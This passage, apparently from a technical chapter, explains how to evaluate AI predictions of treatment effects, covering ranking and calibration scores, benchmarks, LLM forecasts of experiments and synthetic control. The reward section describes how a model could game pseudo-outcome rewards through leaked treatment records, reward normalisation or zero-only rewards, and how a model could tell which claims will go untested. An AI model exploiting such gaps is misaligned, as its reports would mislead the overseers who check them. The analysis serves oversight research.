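Researchers can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an apparent treatment effect. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (2018) assumes a maximum strength for such factors and calculates a range for the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). It traces the idea to an argument about smoking. To explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, an unmeasured hormone would have to make people nine times as likely to smoke, which is hard to believe. An overseer can use the CATE range to reject predictions that fall outside it, but not to rank those inside.

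### Ranking and calibration

Many users of effect predictions only want to know whom to treat first. The Qini curve tests this. Researchers sort people by predicted effect and, for each share at the top of the list, compute the gain from treatment. *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* gives the usual formula, as *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) attributes it to Radcliffe:

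gain = recoveries among the treated − (number treated / number untreated) × recoveries among the untreated

The Qini coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line that random ordering would produce. In the version of the 60/40 trial with a genetic marker, the drug raises recovery by 70 percentage points among carriers, who are half the patients, and lowers it by 30 points among the rest. Treating carriers first gains 35 recoveries per 100 patients by the halfway point, compared with 10 for a random order. Treating everyone else then reduces the gain to 20.

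*Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) uses Qini curves to evaluate models that predict who benefits from monitoring their blood pressure at home. It goes too far when it interprets a flat stretch of the curve as showing that those patients' outcomes don't depend on the programme. A flat stretch only shows that the programme's average effect on them is zero. The programme could be helping some of them and harming as many others.

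The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, generalises the Qini coefficient. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the average effect among the top share u of the list, minus the average effect for everyone:

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top share u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

RATE = ∫ α(u) TOC(u) du

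The researcher estimates the averages from pseudo-outcomes and picks the weights α. Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, while equal weights put more emphasis on the very first people on the list. A RATE near zero can mean either that the model is bad or that the effect hardly varies. If a drug has the same CATE for everyone, even a model that predicts it perfectly scores zero. When Yadlowsky and colleagues applied RATE to two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, they found no significant evidence that the effects varied.

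A ranking score also ignores the size of the predicted effects. Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, proves that adding the same amount to every prediction leaves any such score unchanged, though it can change which predictions are positive and therefore whom a doctor would treat. In a job-training experiment where the rule was to treat everyone with a positive predicted effect, choosing models by ranking scores worked no better than choosing at random. Adjusting the cut-off removed 81% of the loss for models chosen by the Qini coefficient. The problem disappeared when the aim was to treat a fixed share of people, which needs only the order. This evidence comes from repeated splits of a single dataset, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the proof doesn't depend on that dataset. On simulated outcomes that averaged between 2 and 41, Li also found a method that ranked first on the Qini coefficient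 while its effect predictions were off by tens of thousands. Errors this large are a known risk when estimated propensities are close to 0 or 1.

A calibration test checks the sizes of the predicted effects. A model is calibrated if, among people for whom it predicts a 10-point effect, the average effect is 10 points. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, sort people into groups by predicted effect, average the pseudo-outcomes in each group and compare the result with the predictions. The groups must be large. Splitting 750 patients into ten groups leaves 75 in each, and the average doubly robust pseudo-outcome in a group has a standard error of about 11 points in the 60/40 trial. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps of roughly that size between its predictions and the group averages, and squaring them would count all of this noise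 as calibration error.

Xu and Yadlowsky remove most of it by multiplying two gaps for each patient. The first is between her own pseudo-outcome and the effect predicted for her, and the second is between the average pseudo-outcome of the other patients in her group and that same prediction. The noise in the two gaps is unrelated, so it averages out of the product, while real miscalibration remains. They advise testing whether the calibration error exceeds a tolerable size rather than whether it is exactly zero, because a test on a small trial would seldom reject perfect calibration, even for a poor model.

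Chernozhukov and colleagues also group subjects by predicted effect and estimate the average effect in each group. They randomly split the data into one part for fitting the model and another for testing it, repeat this many times, and report the median result, because a researcher who used only one split might keep trying splits until one gave a favourable result.

But a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between patients at all. In the trial with the genetic marker, three models would score as follows, leaving out sampling noise:

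| Predicted effect for carriers / others | Squared error above the minimum | Qini coefficient | Calibration gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70 / −30 points (correct) | 0 | 0.125 | none |
| +20 / +20 points | 0.25 | 0 | none |
| +60 / +10 points | 0.085 | 0.125 | 10 and 40 points |

The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated and the model in the bottom row has a perfect Qini coefficient, but both would have doctors give non-carriers a drug that harms them on average. Squared error against a pseudo-outcome penalises both models. In a large comparison, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) found that scores often disagree in practice too.

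### Congeniality bias

Developers sometimes avoid pseudo-outcomes and check only how well a model predicts the outcomes people actually had. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, explain why this check can favour a model that estimates effects less accurately. Suppose one model overestimates recovery with the drug by 3 points and underestimates recovery without it by 3 points, while another overestimates both by 5. The first model predicts outcomes more accurately, but its estimate of the drug's effect is 6 points too high, while the second model's is exactly right. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) trains language models on the observed answers of people in behavioural trials, so it separately checks whether the simulated participants reproduce the trials' effects.

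Another shortcut is a plug-in score. The scorer fits a CATE model to held-out data and grades each candidate by its distance from that model's estimates. A candidate then gets the best possible grade by reproducing the scorer's estimates, including their mistakes. Kennedy gives a simulated example in which the treatment does nothing, but the outcome varies with a patient characteristic in a complicated way. Fitting separate curves to treated and untreated people and subtracting one from the other gives large effect estimates, even though the true effect is zero. A scorer who used those estimates would mark down a candidate that correctly predicted zero.

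A validation score built with one kind of model tends to favour candidates of the same kind, which Curth and van der Schaar call congeniality bias. They tested for it on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Their ten candidates used five ways of estimating the CATE, each with either linear regression or boosted decision trees. Whenever a score failed to pick the best candidate, they recorded which kind it picked instead. Several plug-in scores clearly favoured candidates that used their own estimation strategy, while scores based on pseudo-outcomes did so less. Almost all the scores favoured candidates built with the same machine-learning method, except the pseudo-outcome scores that used linear regression, which more often picked boosted trees.

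In a randomised trial where the scorer knows the true propensities and uses cross-fitting, a bad outcome model makes the doubly robust pseudo-outcome noisier but can't bias its average towards any candidate. A developer who grades one language model's effect predictions against another's doesn't have this protection, because that is a plug-in score, and two models with similar training data may well share their mistakes.

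### Using a pseudo-outcome as a reward

Suppose a developer trains a language model on records from a coin-toss trial. The model reads what doctors knew about a patient before the toss, reports an effect r and receives a reward of −(Z − r)². Its expected reward is highest when it reports the average effect among patients whose records contain the same information, so the reward is anchored for that CATE. With observational data, the reward is anchored only if the scorer has also recorded everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

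The scorer can use information that the model doesn't receive. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) uses patient characteristics that are available only during training to build doubly robust pseudo-outcomes, then trains a model to predict these pseudo-outcomes from medical records. The model learns the average treatment effect among patients with the same records.

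The reward can test a prediction only against this average. In the 60/40 trial, a prediction of 0.2 has the same expected penalty, 1.96, in population A, where the drug harms nobody, as in population B, where it harms 40%. Squared error would not elicit a more individual prediction even if the scorer could see every ITE. Guo and colleagues show that the expected squared error against the ITE equals the error against the CATE plus a term that no prediction can change. That term is 0.16 in population A and 0.96 in population B, but the best report is 0.2 in both. If a model adds "this drug will cure you" to its report of 0.2, its reward does not change.

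*Computational Identifiability* (2026) reports a matching result from simulations. Models trained to estimate effects from datasets could learn the CATE without seeing counterfactual outcomes, but they needed them to learn the ITE.

Even in a perfect trial, a leak in the records can let wrong effect predictions score better than correct ones. If a later prescription shows which patients got the drug, the model can report the average of Z in each group, which is 1.2 for treated patients and −0.8 for untreated ones. Its expected penalty falls from 1.96 to 0.96, although both numbers are absurd estimates of the effect. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome removes this incentive if its outcome predictions are accurate, because it then averages 0.2 in both groups. Developers should still cut the records off at the coin toss, since later entries may also reveal who recovered.

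The training method can also undo the anchoring. A common form of reinforcement learning makes several attempts at each case, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If the attempts are close together, this division removes the influence of the distance between Z and the reports, so every patient pushes the reports up or down with equal force. For reports between 0 and 1, the 30% of patients with Z = 2 push up and the other 70% push down, so training drives the reported effect towards 0. With the doubly robust pseudo-outcome, 60% push up and 40% push down, so the report climbs towards 1, an effect of 100 points. Without the division, patients whose pseudo-outcome is further from the report push harder, and the pushes balance at 0.2.

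## Testing prediction methods where the true effect is known

Even when nobody can check a prediction, an overseer can test the method that produced it. Researchers find cases where they know the true effect, hide that effect from the method, and measure the error in the method's predictions. Small errors give the overseer some reason to trust the method where the effect is unknown. That reason is stronger the more closely the tested cases resemble the untested ones.

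### Simulated outcomes

In a semi-simulated benchmark, researchers take the recorded characteristics of real people and generate their outcomes with formulas. The researchers therefore know both Y(1) and Y(0) for everyone, but they show the method only one. The IHDP benchmark covers 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program and keeps their real treatment assignments but replaces their outcomes. ACIC 2016 uses 4,802 records from a study of pregnancies and simulates both the treatment assignments and the outcomes. Twins relies less on formulas. Each of its 11,400 units is a pair of twins, and the treatment is being the heavier twin. Y(1) is the heavier twin's survival, and Y(0) is the lighter twin's.

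The usual error measure is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE). Despite the name, lower is better. Researchers usually report its square root:

√PEHE = √(average of (predicted effect − true effect)²)

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits the squared error into the error in the average effect and the error in how the effect varies between people. In the trial with the genetic marker, where the true effects are +70 and −30 points, a model that predicts +20 for everyone has a root-mean-square error of 50 points, all of it from missing the variation. A model that predicts +80 and −20 gets the variation right but overestimates the average effect, so its root-mean-square error is 10 points.

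In a simulation, researchers can even grade predictions of the individual treatment effect (ITE), but only because the designer decided how each person's outcomes with and without treatment depend on each other. In Jung and colleagues' main benchmark, each simulated person has the same random noise in both cases, so everyone's ITE equals the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for their characteristics. Nobody can check whether this is also true of real patients.

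Panagopoulos tested whether PEHE favours the same methods as scores that can be computed on real data, using 19 methods, 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. DragonNet, a neural network, had the best average PEHE. On the same semi-simulated benchmark, its average rank was 13 by the effect among the top 20% of its list, 12.3 by the Qini coefficient and 10.3 by RATE. A method picked at random would rank 10th on average.

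PEHE may be less at fault than these numbers suggest. Each is an average over just three families of benchmark, and in one of them, Twins, every method had a root error of 0.32 or 0.33, so first place there means almost nothing. DragonNet's results on IHDP also look inconsistent. Its root error there is 0.65. The loss from a wrong choice is never larger than the error in the prediction behind it, so if a doctor treated exactly the patients for whom DragonNet predicts a benefit, the average loss compared with perfect choices would be at most 0.65. Yet the average outcome under DragonNet's choices is 10.4, against 17.1 under the best of the other methods, so the two figures can't describe the same simulated children. If DragonNet ran on different simulations from the rest, its ranks on IHDP mean little.

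Panagopoulos also compared whole rankings, so the result depends less on any one method. On a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation, the three ranking scores had an average agreement of 0.256 with PEHE and two similar measures, but only 0.355 with one another.

Disagreement between two scores does not show which one is wrong. In a simulation, PEHE directly measures the error in the predicted effects. Qini and RATE do not account for the size of the effects and depend on noisy outcomes, so a model may rank low by chance, or because it gets the sizes nearly right but the order slightly wrong.

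It matters to an overseer whether methods that do well on simulated outcomes also do well on real ones. Panagopoulos found that the methods ranked differently on semi-simulated and real datasets, even when he used the same scoring measures on both. He suggests that methods do better on a simulation when their assumptions match its formulas. His closest comparison uses nearly 14 million advertising records from the company Criteo, once with customers' real purchases and once with simulated outcomes for the same people. Several of the six methods he tried did well on both versions, but a different method came first on each. This comparison also used different scoring measures for the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of simulating the outcomes.

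Simulations seem most useful for finding failures, because researchers can change one thing and know how the estimates should respond. Jung and colleagues tested causal foundation models, networks that train on many simulated datasets and then estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. When they reversed the influence of a confounder but kept the true effects the same, the estimates of a model called CausalPFN changed. When they doubled the true effects, the estimates of another model, Do-PFN, largely failed to change with them. They also withheld the mother's marital status from the IHDP dataset, and most methods' errors rose markedly, partly because marital status also changed the size of the simulated effects. With real data, an overseer could not have measured these errors, because the true effects would have been unknown.

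### Outcomes the treatment could not have changed

Real data do contain one effect that researchers know for every person. A treatment can't change what happened before it, so its effect on an earlier outcome is zero for everyone. Epidemiologists call an outcome that the treatment can't affect a negative control outcome.

Jung and colleagues built a test from three randomised trials by having methods estimate a treatment's effect on outcomes measured before it began, where the true effect is zero. One trial compared two drug treatments for HIV, and the outcome was patients' earlier immune-cell counts. The other two, in Pennsylvania and Illinois, offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, and the outcome was their earlier earnings. Each method's score was its average squared estimate over 40 random splits of each dataset.

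The ranks below are out of ten methods and compare these results with those from two semi-simulated benchmarks. The X-learner predicts each person's missing outcome and learns from the differences between that prediction and the observed outcome. The S-learner fits one prediction model that treats the drug or bonus as an ordinary input. CausalFM is a causal foundation model, and CFRNet is a neural network trained to make treated and untreated groups comparable.

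| Method | ACIC 2016 | Simulated job-training data | Known zeros (HIV, Pennsylvania, Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-learner | 1 | 10 | 7, 7, 7 |
| S-learner | 3 | 7 | 1, 1, 3 |
| CausalFM | 9 | 8 | 2, 2, 1 |
| CFRNet | joint 7 | 1 | 9, 10, 6 |

Scores varied a lot between repetitions, so small differences in rank mean little. But CausalFM ranked first or second on every test where the true effect was known to be zero, and second to last on ACIC 2016, where the task is mostly to find effects that exist. The X-learner ranked first on one semi-simulated benchmark and last on another.

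A method that always reports zero would get a perfect score on the known-zero test. A method that shrinks every estimate to a tenth of its size would cut its squared error on known zeros by 99%, but it would also turn a correct estimate that a drug adds 20 points into an estimate of 2. If a developer used known zeros as the only reward, training would teach the model to report zero for everything.

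Because these trials were randomised, the treated and untreated groups differed in their earlier outcomes only by chance, so the test shows whether a method detects an effect where there is only chance variation. In observational data, testing a method on an effect known to be zero can reveal a more important problem, which is that the groups were different from the start. This is the case if a drug appears to have improved patients' health in the year before they took it.

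Comparing earlier outcomes between treated and untreated patients only catches hidden differences that had already affected those outcomes. Suppose doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients whose condition has just begun to improve. Last year's outcomes would look the same in both groups, so the check would find nothing, but this year's outcomes would differ even if the drug had no effect.

Testers also have to disguise the timing from language models, because a model that reads "cell count before treatment" can answer zero from that phrase alone, without estimating anything.

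### Recovering a trial's result without randomisation

Researchers can use the average effect measured in a randomised trial to check methods that estimate the same effect from non-randomised data. The economist Robert LaLonde tried this in 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) returns to his data.

LaLonde used the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects. The estimated gain in annual earnings from the trial was about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys. He tried seven regression methods common at the time, using several versions of these comparison groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if the training had cut people's earnings. They also varied widely, and tests of how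 well each regression fitted the data gave little help in picking the ones close to the trial's result.

The survey respondents were a poor comparison group. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba had more success with the same programme. They kept only men whose 1974 earnings were on record and compared them with survey respondents who had similar propensity scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's, but restricting the sample had raised the trial's own estimate from $886 to $1,794. The new figure came from only 445 people, so chance alone could move it by hundreds of dollars.

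Imbens and Xu report that various modern methods give similar estimates once researchers restrict the data to comparable people. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are correct, because all the methods assume that the records capture every relevant difference between the groups. Imbens and Xu tested that assumption on earnings from before the programme, where the true effect is zero, and the results generally did not support it. An estimate that matches the trial may therefore do so partly by luck, because its errors cancel out. Imbens and Xu conclude that non-experimental methods can "sometimes" reproduce an experiment's result.

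One training programme can't show how often a method recovers the true effect. Medical researchers have tested more cases through target trial emulation, in which they write a trial protocol and apply it to existing health records. The protocol specifies who may enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the project chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose main features could be measured in claims data. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* reports that some of the trials were still running when the project selected them, so there was not yet a published result that researchers could adjust their analysis to match.

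The correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found a lower figure in a wider set of studies:

| | All 106 pairs | The 62 closest emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial's result | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |

For the other 44 pairs, the second figure works out to 68%. It would be about 95% if emulations and trials measured the same effect and differed only by chance. This measure can make a weak study look better than it is, because a small trial's wide margin of error is compatible with almost any estimate. On average, the emulated effect was 0.97 times the trial's on the ratio scale these studies use, but that near-perfect average included 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes.

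A mismatch can arise without hidden confounding. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs in which three differences in design explained much of the disagreement. Some trials started treatment in hospital, which claims data don't record. Some took patients off an existing drug at the start, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking it sooner. In such cases, the emulation may correctly estimate a slightly different effect.

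### Asking language models to predict experiments

A language model can predict the result of an experiment from a description alone, so researchers can test it on any experiment whose result it hasn't read. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments in the United States. They prompted it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

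The published version is Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. It also tests predictions on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. The predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects there, but about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. The predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley.

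Correlation does not measure this error. If a model predicts exactly twice the true effect every time, its predictions correlate perfectly with the truth, but each is off by the size of the effect itself, so its squared error is the same as if it had always predicted zero. Halving the predictions would fix this, provided the model also predicts twice the true effect in the next experiment.

A model may also have read the results it seems to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, which are likely to appear in training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff and found that the correlations remained high.

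In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists register before an experiment, and scored the models' predictions only on papers whose results first appeared after each model's cutoff. The models had no web access. She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. They recalled none from the papers she kept, but did recall some from papers she had excluded. She also removed the best-predicted papers, up to about half the sample, in case leaks explained them, and the models still beat a simple benchmark on the rest.

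The clean sample for GPT-6 Astra was 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of the model's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Part of that error is sampling noise in the experiments. When Vivalt subtracted this noise for the papers where that was possible, the model's error fell to 0.015, about 60% lower than the 0.038 from always predicting zero. Astra also showed little of GPT-4's exaggeration. When its forecast rose by one point, the reported effect rose by about 0.86. The two studies used different experiments and ways of asking for predictions, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

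Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. Results were harder to predict where the ranges were wide, so the width of a range gave some indication of when a prediction was likely to be wrong.

These tests check predicted effects, but developers often settle for the easier check of whether simulated people give realistic answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of training, a finetuned model's distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than the original model's. But more realistic answers don't necessarily make the predicted effects more accurate.

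Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured errors in individual answers and errors in estimated treatment effects for the same simulated people. They used a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Three language models predicted answers about as well as regressions fitted to real responses, but the models' errors in the effects were about twice as large as the regressions'.

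Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt gave the most realistic answers in all three models, but increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 to 44 points. A developer without experimental results would have chosen this prompt for its realism. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the size of these errors may not apply to current ones. But in current models too, small errors in two groups' answers can add up to a large error in the difference between the groups.

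Most of this evidence concerns averages over all participants, but an overseer interested in the CATE needs to know whether a model can predict who responds more. Interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, give a rough indication. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

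### From tested cases to untested ones

If a method has passed 30 out of 30 tests and the next case comes at random from the same pool, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the method's failure rate is below about 10%. Related tests provide less evidence than independent ones. Vivalt's 862 questions, for example, come from 21 papers, and a few outlying papers largely determine the average error.

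Untested cases rarely come from the same population as tested ones. Of the 541 articles that Wang and colleagues rejected after reading them in full, 446 emulated a hypothetical trial, so there was no real result to compare with. The review also left out policies and behavioural programmes because they are hard to standardise. Since 93% of its pairs concern drugs, it offers little support for an estimate of what a rejected health-insurance law would have done. To test her models, Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but only 1,459 reached the main analysis, mostly because the papers reported no matching result. Her sample also favours experiments with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict.

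An overseer can partly make up for this by looking for warning signs in the new case, such as Vivalt's wide ranges or an apparent effect on an earlier outcome. In exploratory analyses, Wang and colleagues found that emulations agreed less well with trials when the patients differed in age or sex, when the treatment worked slowly, or when the records captured the outcome poorly. An overseer can check for all three without knowing the true effect.

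No record of success on trials extends to the ITE, however, because trials supply only averages.

Tests can anchor a reward even for claims that nobody ends up testing, as long as the model can't tell which claims those are. Suppose a claim has probability s of going to a trial, whatever the model reports, and earns a fixed reward otherwise. Its expected reward is

s × (expected score in the trial) + (1 − s) × (fixed reward)

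For any s above zero, the report that maximises the trial score also maximises this. A developer could therefore run trials on a random 5% of a model's claims about average drug effects and give the model an incentive to be honest about all of them, though the model would need more claims to learn the same amount. For a law that a legislature has already rejected, s is zero, and the model can infer this from the question. Its report about that law can't change its reward, so its answer depends on whether habits it learned on testable claims carry over.

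## Estimating what would have happened under another policy

When a single state passes a law, researchers have only one treated unit and can't repeat the experiment, so they can't average out chance differences as they do in a drug trial. After a tobacco law, for example, they may know exactly how many cigarettes the state sold each year but not how many it would have sold under its old laws.

They want to know the state's individual treatment effect (ITE) in each year after the law. They observe Y(1) and must estimate Y(0). A common method called synthetic control estimates Y(0) using data from places that didn't pass the law.

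### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell, but they had already been falling faster in California than elsewhere. In 1988, sales per person were about 27% higher in the rest of the country, so the national average was a poor guide to how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the programme.

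In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built a better comparison. They first excluded the District of Columbia and 11 states that had introduced their own tobacco programmes or large cigarette taxes, which left 38 states for the comparison.

They then computed a weight for each remaining state so that the weighted average matched California before the programme on past cigarette sales and on predictors of smoking, such as cigarette prices and the share of young people. The weights could not be negative and had to sum to one. Utah received 33.4% of the weight, Nevada 23.4%, Montana 19.9%, Colorado 16.4% and Connecticut 6.9%. The other 33 states received none. This "synthetic California" sold 91.6 packs per person in 1988, compared with 90.1 in the real California.

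Finally, they kept the weights fixed and applied them to sales from 1989 onwards:

effect in year t = California's sales in year t − Σ (weight of state j × sales of state j in year t)

Over the next 12 years, California's sales were on average almost 20 packs per person lower than synthetic California's, a drop of about 25%. By 2000, the gap had reached 26 packs.

The method assumes that national trends affect some states more than others, for reasons nobody has recorded. If a weighted average of states follows California through 19 years of such trends, it probably responds to them much as California does, and should keep doing so. Abadie and colleagues prove that, under a model of this kind, if the match is good, the bias shrinks as the number of years before the policy grows. A match over only a few years could easily be luck. The method also assumes that nothing else affected California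 alone after 1988, which can't be checked with sales from before 1989.

For a state that rejected a law, Y(1) is missing instead. Researchers could build a synthetic version of that state from several states that passed the law, if they make the same assumption that Meyer and Wyse needed for the states that didn't expand Medicaid.

### Placebo tests in time and space

To check the method, a researcher can pretend that the policy came earlier. For California, she could set the start at 1980, choose weights using only the 1970s, and see whether synthetic California matches the real one from 1980 to 1988. A large gap would be a warning, because the programme didn't exist yet and couldn't have caused it.

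Passing this test doesn't guarantee accurate predictions later. Ferguson and Ross (2020), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, built a synthetic version of Virginia, which had no such programme. The synthetic version matched Virginia's sales well before 1989 but predicted its sales in 2000 poorly. Another set of weights would have predicted the 2000 figure exactly and matched the earlier years only slightly less well, so the earlier years gave little reason to prefer the weights that failed.

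A researcher can also pretend that the policy happened elsewhere. Abadie and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of the 38 comparison states, as if that state had adopted the programme. Some states were impossible to match. New Hampshire sold the most cigarettes per person every year before the programme, so no average of other states could reach its level. The average squared error of its match before the programme was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. When they kept only the states with an error of at most twice California's, 19 remained, and California's drop was larger than any of theirs.

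If the programme had no effect and each of the 20 states was equally likely to adopt it, the adopting state would show the largest drop one time in 20, a p-value of 0.05. To avoid choosing a cut-off for poor matches, Abadie and colleagues also divided each state's squared error after 1988 by its squared error before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

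A p-value of 1 in 20 does not mean there is a 5% chance that the programme did nothing. The p-value also assumes that adoption was random, which Abadie and colleagues call a restrictive condition. A state where people are already turning against smoking is more likely to vote for a tobacco programme, and its cigarette sales might have dropped anyway. The ranking also doesn't show what caused the drop, because any other event that cut smoking only in California after 1988 would have put it first too.

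The number of comparison units also limits how strong the evidence can be. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) proves that, with N units and random assignment, a valid placebo test cannot reject at a level below 1/N, however large the effect. With 39 states, the test could not find any policy's effect significant at the 1% level.

A third check is to leave out one comparison state at a time, such as Utah, and recalculate the effect. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends heavily on that state. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. Ferguson and Ross tried this check on the 38 states without a programme, where they knew the right answer. For 29 of them, the real outcome fell outside the range of leave-one-out predictions. The check only tests for the mistake of giving weight to a single unsuitable state, so it can miss errors that push all the predictions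 in the same direction.

### Forecasting from a place's own past

Researchers can instead estimate Y(0) by forecasting a place's outcomes from its own history. They fit a model to the years before the policy, project it forward, and treat the gap between the projection and the real outcomes as the effect. This method needs no comparison states, but it assumes the old patterns would have continued without the policy. A forecast made in 1988 could not have accounted for the legal settlement of 1998, after which tobacco companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack nationwide. That increase also affected comparison states, so it would mostly cancel out of a synthetic control estimate.

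Comparison states cause trouble when the policy affects them as well, which economists call a spillover. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, show that forecasts can still work when every comparison unit is affected, at least in the short term. Suppose California's programme really lowers its own sales by 20 packs per person. With no other errors, the two methods would give these estimates:

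| What else happens | Drop estimated from other states | Drop estimated from California's past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| The programme also lowers sales in comparison states by 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A price rise lowers sales by 10 everywhere | 20 | 30 |
| Another state's programme lowers sales in California by 4 | 24 | 24 |

In the last row, both methods attribute the other state's effect to California's programme. 24 is the correct combined effect of the two programmes on California, but neither method can separate the two programmes' effects without more information about how the effects spread.

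Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If Californians started buying cigarettes in Nevada, recorded sales would fall in California and rise in Nevada without anyone smoking less. A rise of 10 packs per person in Nevada would add 2.3 packs to synthetic California, because Nevada has 23.4% of the weight. Abadie and colleagues judge that spillovers were probably small. They cite evidence that long distances kept cross-border purchases low, and argue that if anti-smoking attitudes had spread to other states, their estimate would be too small.

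### Sensitivity to a hidden cause

Epidemiologists often report a sensitivity analysis as an E-value, the strength that a hidden cause would need to explain away the whole result. If one group's average outcome is R times the other's, with the larger number on top so that R is above 1, then

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

California's sales were about 25% lower than synthetic California's, so R = 1/0.75 = 1.33 and the E-value is 1.33 + √0.44 = 2. To explain this gap, a hidden characteristic would have to be at least twice as common in the comparison states as in California and at least double the number of cigarettes people buy. If one of these ratios were larger, the other could be smaller. For example, if everyone in the comparison states had the characteristic and half of Californians did, average purchases would be in the ratio 2 to 1.5, a 25% gap. California and synthetic California matched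 closely until 1988, so this difference would also have to appear after that.

Small effects are much easier to explain away. For the 2.5% fall in mortality that Meyer and Wyse attribute to Medicaid expansion, the same formula gives an E-value of about 1.19. A hidden cause that was 19% more common in the states that didn't expand, and raised the risk of death by 19%, could account for the whole effect. Because their study compared changes in mortality, the cause would have to emerge around the time of the expansion. The E-value doesn't show whether any such cause exists, so an overseer still has to judge how plausible one is.

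Ferguson and Ross instead apply synthetic control to each untreated unit, measure the placebo error, and ask what the policy's effect could be if the estimate for the treated unit were equally wrong. If the estimated drop is 26 packs and a placebo state's error is 10, the range is roughly 16 to 36 packs. For the California estimate to be compatible with no effect, its weights would have to be more wrong than those for about 95% of the other states. For the estimated effect of German reunification on the country's GDP to disappear, the error would have to be larger than those for 14 of 16 comparison countries. For the 1980 arrival of Cuban migrants in Miami, a median-sized error was enough to make the estimated effect on low wages compatible with zero.

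This comparison assumes that California's error is the same kind as other states' errors. If growing hostility to smoking both got the programme passed and reduced sales, California's error could be larger than any other state's.

### What to ask of an AI system's policy claim

An AI system that estimates that a law prevented 3,000 deaths should report which places it used for comparison, how it weighted them, which years it covered, and why it left out other places. An overseer can then ask for the placebo results, including the poorly matched cases, and for the range of effects that would be possible if the comparison were as wrong as it was in the placebo cases. If the law could have affected the comparison places, the system should also report whether that would raise or lower its estimate.

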